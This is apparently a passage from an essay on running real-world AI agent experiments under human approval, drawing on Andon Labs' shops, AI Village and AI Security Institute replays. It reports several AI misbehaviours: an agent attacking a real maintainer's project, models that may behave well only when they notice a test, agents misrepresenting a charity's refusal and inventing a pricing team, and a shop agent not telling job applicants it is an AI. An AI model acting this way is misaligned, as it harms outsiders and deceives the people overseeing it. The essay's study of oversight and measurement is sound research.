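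This reply works only for a team that has evidence about its own approvers. A team that has never measured how often its approvers catch bad emails can say that a person approved an email, but not that approval made the email less likely to be bad. Before the experiment starts, the team can write down why the agent needs to contact outsiders, what catch rate it expects and what result would make it stop the experiment, then have someone outside the study review the answers. This is a small version of what Green asks of governments.

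The criticism also affects who should approve. Approvers need the authority to pause the agent or change its goal, because someone who can only accept or reject single emails can't fix the cause of repeated problems. They also need paid time for the work and shouldn't be penalized for slowing the study down. This rules out giving the whole queue to the most junior person on the team. The lead researcher has the authority but also the strongest interest in getting results, so the second approver for the riskiest actions should come from outside the project.

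The lead should still review requests from the queue regularly and take the same seeded tests as everyone else, because someone who has handled 40 requests in a row is less likely to schedule 200 for a colleague. If a bad message gets through, the lead should also answer the recipient personally.

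## How approval changes what the experiment shows

Approval done well protects the dairy's clerk, but it also changes the shop the team set out to study. The agent waits for answers that an unsupervised agent wouldn't need. Approvers block its worst proposals, so nobody learns what those would have led to. The shop's accounts include the effects of approvers' corrections, which makes the agent's decisions look better than they were. An agent that expects its proposals to be reviewed may also make different ones.

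### Waiting for an answer

An agent takes its next step within seconds, but the person it is waiting for may take much longer to respond. In one of its vending businesses, Andon Labs had two agents running daily operations under a third that acted as chief executive. Staff handled refunds by hand, and one evening they were slow to respond as customers asked for their money back. After waiting a little over 30 minutes, the chief executive, running on Claude Sonnet 4, described the situation to itself as an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE CRISIS". According to Andon Labs, it wrote many similar passages and created a lot of notes and tasks with almost no practical meaning.

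The agent had to wait only because it couldn't pay refunds itself, so the episode can't show how often an unsupervised shop would break down like this. Its reaction is still a finding about the model, because every shop has to wait for somebody, such as a courier or a bank. Andon Labs also saw the same inflated language when nobody was waiting for anything. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the chief executive called a possible $500 a month "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". Andon Labs thinks agents make each other's language more inflated over time, and in extreme cases they stopped using their tools efficiently.

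A team can vary the wait for approval to see how much of an agent's behaviour it causes. It could randomly assign requests to be answered after five minutes or four hours, then compare what the agent does while it waits. If a slow supplier sets off the same behaviour as a slow approver, the approval gate isn't the cause. The team could also have the software pause the agent until the decision arrives. This prevents a crisis during the wait but also hides how the agent copes with waiting.

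Delay also distorts the accounts. Suppose the usual seller has run out of Chocomel and the shop has six cartons left, about a day's sales. The agent proposes a first order with another seller that delivers the next day. If the approver answers at once, the milk arrives as the last carton sells. If the approver takes two days, the shop has no milk for two days and loses sales of about 11 cartons. The agent then looks like a poor planner, and it may be one, since it could have allowed for the wait and ordered sooner. But nobody can judge that without knowing when the agent asked and when the approver answered.

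### Replies that never come

Approvers mostly reject the requests they think will go wrong, so what the team learns about outcomes comes mainly from actions that looked harmless.

Some faults appear only after someone outside the experiment responds. The AI Village agents, for example, turned polite refusals from Heifer International into a false claim that the charity had validated their benefits tool. If an approver had stopped the first email, Heifer would not have had to reply, but nobody would have discovered that the agents could misrepresent a refusal this way.

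An approver who gives the agent a reason for rejecting a purchase can still learn part of what the purchase would have shown. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the staff told the agent, Mona, that they couldn't cook the 120 eggs it had bought. Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. An approver who had refused the order because the café has no stove might well have heard the same suggestion, without paying for any eggs. But the approver would not have learned how people respond to living with the agent's purchases. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and according to Willison, the baristas eventually started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf of its odd purchases in view of the customers.

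### Good decisions that started with a person

An approver can improve an agent's record without editing any of its requests. One of Andon Labs' vending agents started a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for that price. After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. It asked the company for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

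Someone who saw only the cancellations would think the agent had caught its own mistake. Andon Labs reports that such reminders, from staff or well-meaning customers, help keep its agents on track. The reminders don't involve an action held for approval, so a log of only proposals and decisions will miss them. The team should also log its reminders and any question that pointed the agent towards an answer.

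The reasons approvers give for rejecting requests have the same effect. If an approver writes "buy 24 cartons from the usual seller instead" and the agent does so, the second order is partly the approver's work, much as if a proxy had quietly corrected it. The agent may also save the advice in its notes and plan better for the rest of the month. This helps the shop, but a team that wants to know what the agent can do alone should score its first attempt at each task, before any feedback, and mark later attempts as assisted.

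### Agents that expect a check

In August 2025, Andon Labs treated models' awareness of their unusual situation mainly as a future problem. It wrote that it might move to less adversarial sites if models improved and became aware of it. But it already gave its agents a place for notes, told them nobody else could see the notes, and monitored what they wrote. This works only as long as the agents believe the notes are private, and the company has described the practice in a public report.

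By 2026, models recognised tests often enough to complicate the results. In October, the AI Security Institute published simulated replays of its July incident, which provide some of the best evidence of this. Järviniemi and colleagues took the original session up to just before Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project. They condensed it into a summary, as the testing software had done during the real run, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, while another program without internet access made up the replies to its commands.

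With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to say, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack worked in 22 of 25 runs. A team therefore can't assume that an agent will take more care because its instructions say the dairy is real, or rely on asking the agent what it thinks is right instead of watching what it does.

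The institute also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that somebody was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, in 2 per cent of runs. The newer models did so much more often, so the improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which it was. Järviniemi and colleagues' caution seems right, since a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would have produced the same results.

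Models can also make the opposite mistake of taking real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did in July. OpenAI has found that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic. An agent in a live shop might conclude that the dairy is imaginary and that a false promise to it does no harm.

However, expecting a test is different from expecting an approver. None of these experiments ran the same agent with and without a person who had to sign off, so it isn't known whether approval makes agents more careful or leads them to rely on the approver. Mythos 5 relied on other people's caution in a similar way in one of its arguments. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it sometimes reasoned that responsible designers would never build an exercise around attacking a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

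A team can test for this effect in a simulation before the live experiment. The team gives the agent the same 100 shop tasks twice, once with a notice that a person checks every order and once with a notice that orders go straight to the seller, and compares how many bad proposals the agent makes in each run.

### A shop whose agent has a card

Andon Labs has since let an agent work with far fewer approvals. The company signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told the agent to make a profit. Luna hired the staff, and it chooses the stock and sets the prices.

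Accounts differ on which of Luna's decisions still need a person's approval. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's first two weeks, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, consignment deals with artists and changes to staff schedules, none of which a person approved first. Luna takes problems with broken tools and doubts about strategy to "the Board". In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna named an Andon Labs employee who handles "approvals on certain things", and said that the board signs off on large capital spending, opening hours and policy changes. But Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* lists opening hours among the decisions the company had handed to Luna. Luna's own account of its supervision is weak evidence, because another Andon Labs agent made up an entire pricing team.

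People also have the last word on dismissals. The workers are formally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, Fortune reports. When one of them was dismissed for being late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna recommended the dismissal, and people at the company reviewed it and carried it out, according to The Next Web. It still made news as the first time an AI had fired somebody. Luna had given the worker warnings and arranged extra training for months, but had lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

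Many of Luna's mistakes got through. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 left over on the shop floor. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that it over-ordered candles too. It picked a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask somebody to come in. When two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it. The doctors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

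The company would have learned almost as much from the seat cover order if a human had needed to approve it, because the order would have looked just as absurd in a proposal log. The two weeks of emails are more informative because they came from a chain of small failures (an agent offline, an employee without authority, payment links that didn't work) that an approver would not have seen in any single request.

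Luna interviewed job applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell them that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in a job listing would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. One woman it hired told Sources that the call had gone smoothly, but that it was jarring to learn near the end that she was talking to an AI. The vending machine experiments could not have shown this behavior because they had no staff to recruit.

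Comparing the shop with the vending machines doesn't show what removing approval does, because Andon Labs also changed the business, the people the agent dealt with, the agent's powers and the model. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while many of the worst episodes at the vending machines involved Sonnet 4. To isolate that effect, the company would have to run the same shop with and without approval.

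### Counting proposals as well as actions

Suppose an agent makes 400 proposals in a month, of which 30 are bad. The approver stops 21 of the bad ones and approves everything else. The team carries out 379 actions, and nine of those are bad.

| | Bad | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent proposed | 30 | 400 | 7.5% |
| What the team carried out | 9 | 379 | 2.4% |

The lower figure measures the agent and this approver together, and it is the one that matters to the people who received the emails. Anyone considering running the same agent without an approver needs the higher figure. If the team publishes only the 2.4 per cent, the agent will appear about three times as reliable as it was.

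A reader who knows the approver's catch rate can undo the distortion. If e is the share of bad actions among those carried out, c is the catch rate and the approver refuses no good requests, the share of bad proposals is:

b = e ÷ (1 − c + ec)

Here the catch rate c is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7, and the formula recovers the 7.5 per cent of proposals that were bad. The same executed record would imply 4.6 per cent if the catch rate were 50 per cent, and 19.6 per cent if it were 90 per cent. An executed rate published without the catch rate therefore provides little information about the agent.

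The nine bad actions that got through are hard to find because the approver didn't recognise them as bad. A second person has to score the approved actions without seeing who approved them or how long each approval took. At 90 seconds each, scoring all 379 takes about nine and a half hours. Scoring a random sample of 100 is quicker but gives a much less precise estimate. If the scorer finds two bad actions in the sample, the number among all 379 could plausibly be from two to 27, and the agent's rate of bad actions from about 6 to 12 per cent.

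The team also has to decide how to count retries. If 15 of the 400 proposals were corrected versions of rejected ones, the agent made only 385 first attempts, and 7.8 per cent of those were bad. An edited request should count as bad if the original would have done harm, even if the version that went out was fine.

For a reader to judge the result, the team should report three further things from the log: the intervention rate, which is the share of proposals that approvers rejected or changed, the waiting times, and the unrequested help. The average wait isn't enough, because one request left over a weekend can matter more than 50 quick decisions. The paragraph in the published results might read:

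> The agent proposed 400 outbound actions. A scorer who did not know the approvers' decisions judged 30 of them bad (7.5 per cent). Approvers rejected 21 of the bad actions and no others, an intervention rate of 5.25 per cent. Of the 379 actions we carried out, nine were bad (2.4 per cent). Half of the decisions took less than 25 minutes, and one in ten took more than 14 hours. Staff also gave the agent 12 reminders or hints it had not asked for.

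Publishing the log itself, with outsiders' names removed, is better still, because other researchers may disagree about what counts as bad and can then count again using their own definitions.

### Recovering some of the realism

Scoring proposals takes the fewest resources and puts nobody outside the experiment at risk. It works better with several grades than with a single "bad" mark. The institute's researchers recorded how far each run got, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver harmful code. All eight models often investigated outsiders, but two never tried to deliver the code. A single mark for any interest in an outsider would not have shown that difference. A shop's team could similarly give one grade for finding a journalist's private address and another for submitting an email to that address for approval. But a score is still someone's guess about what would have happened.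 AI Village's staff knew their agents well and were still surprised by how angry people were about the thank-you emails.

Instead of guessing how the agent would have handled a reply to a rejected message, a team can simulate one. If the live agent got the simulated reply, it might plan next week's stock around an answer that a dairy never sent. It is better to copy the agent's state when it makes the request, as the institute did, and continue the copy in a simulation while the live agent receives the real rejection. Andon Labs could have used this method to see how its agent handled an answer from MIT without bothering MIT.

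The copy may detect that it is in a simulation, however. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools' replies were fabricated in 89 per cent of the institute's 100-scenario runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays. The figure was 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the others. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a more convincing simulation, whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. Newer models may still detect such a simulation, so a team should read the copy's reasoning before trusting what the copy did.

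Recipients who have agreed to take part give real answers. A team might offer ten small suppliers a fee to let an AI email them at some point in the next six months. By the time the message comes, most will have stopped watching for it. They will still be unusual, since they agreed to take part. Volunteers who know about the study may also be kinder than strangers, or much more mischievous. Andon Labs accepts that it loses some realism because its office customers like to trick the agents.

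For low-stakes actions, the team can skip approval for a random share. Say the shop's agent proposes 200 orders under $50 from known sellers, and the software sends 40 of them straight through. The software has to select each order after the agent submits it, so that the agent can't know which orders a person will see. Because the selection is random, the team can compare the 40 fairly with the other 160 and learn how waiting and correction affect the shop's sales.

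Forty actions are too few to measure a failure rate, because three bad orders among them would fit a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 20 per cent. The team will learn more by following what happened after each action. It should sample only from actions whose consequences fall on the team itself, because outsiders, such as a clerk at a dairy, gain nothing from being included in a random sample.

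Over a longer study, the team can loosen approval in stages. As a rule of thumb, after n actions without a serious fault, the true rate of such faults is probably below 3 ÷ n, provided that the actions are alike and the agent hasn't changed. The rate is therefore probably below about 3 per cent after 100 proposals without a serious fault, and below about 1 per cent after 300.

| Stage | Goes ahead without approval | Next stage begins after | Return to the previous stage after |
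|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing outbound | 100 order proposals with no serious fault | Not applicable |
| 2 | Orders of up to $50 from known sellers | 300 proposed replies with no serious fault | One order that breaks a limit |
| 3 | Also factual replies to people who wrote first | No further stage | One complaint from outside |

Messages to strangers stay behind the approval gate throughout. Changing the model or the goal starts the count again.

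The team has to write down its rule for loosening approval before the study starts. Otherwise it is likely to loosen approval when everyone is tired of it, or after a good week that was partly luck. Andon Labs planned to keep a person in the loop until it was "certain" of its safeguards, but the plan doesn't specify how to judge that. A preset rule also lets readers see that the team didn't choose the dates to suit the results. Because the season and the agent's notes will have changed too, the rule alone can't show that looser approval caused a change in sales, but random release within each stage can.

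### What only strangers can show

None of these methods can show how people who have not been asked to take part will treat an agent. The employee at Andon Market told Sources that what customers do most consistently is try to bargain with Luna for a discount. A simulated customer haggles only if its designers think to include haggling. Designers would also have to guess whether a supplier answers an email from an AI, whether job applicants hang up, and whether a town gets tired of the fifth such shop.

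The experiment burdens some people more than others. Visitors to the shop lose a few minutes and can walk out. Andon Labs, to its credit, protects the workers by employing them itself. But the applicants Luna turned down also gave their time to the experiment, some without knowing it was one, and had no contract to protect them. Petersson told Good Morning America that the purpose is to measure failure modes that might be removed from future models. If that succeeds, developers will benefit, and perhaps everyone who later deals with AI managers, but those applicants will gain hardly anything.

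AI Village's organisers defended real access by saying that real tasks need it. That is true for some questions, but it doesn't settle who should bear the consequences of investigating them. Experts who discussed the AI Security Institute's July incident with Scientific American emphasised supervision. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called giving the agents internet access "good science and reasonable practice", but said it needed purpose-built monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Monitoring could have ended the incident within minutes instead of three days, but it would not have spared the first person an agent contacted.

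When an experiment needs strangers, the team can at least let them choose whether to take part. Andon Market could state in its job listings that an AI conducts the interviews, and it could pay applicants for the call. Everyone who took the call would then know they were speaking to an AI. Luna raised the concern that such a notice would deter good candidates. How many people it deters is worth measuring, and the shop could estimate this from the number of applications.
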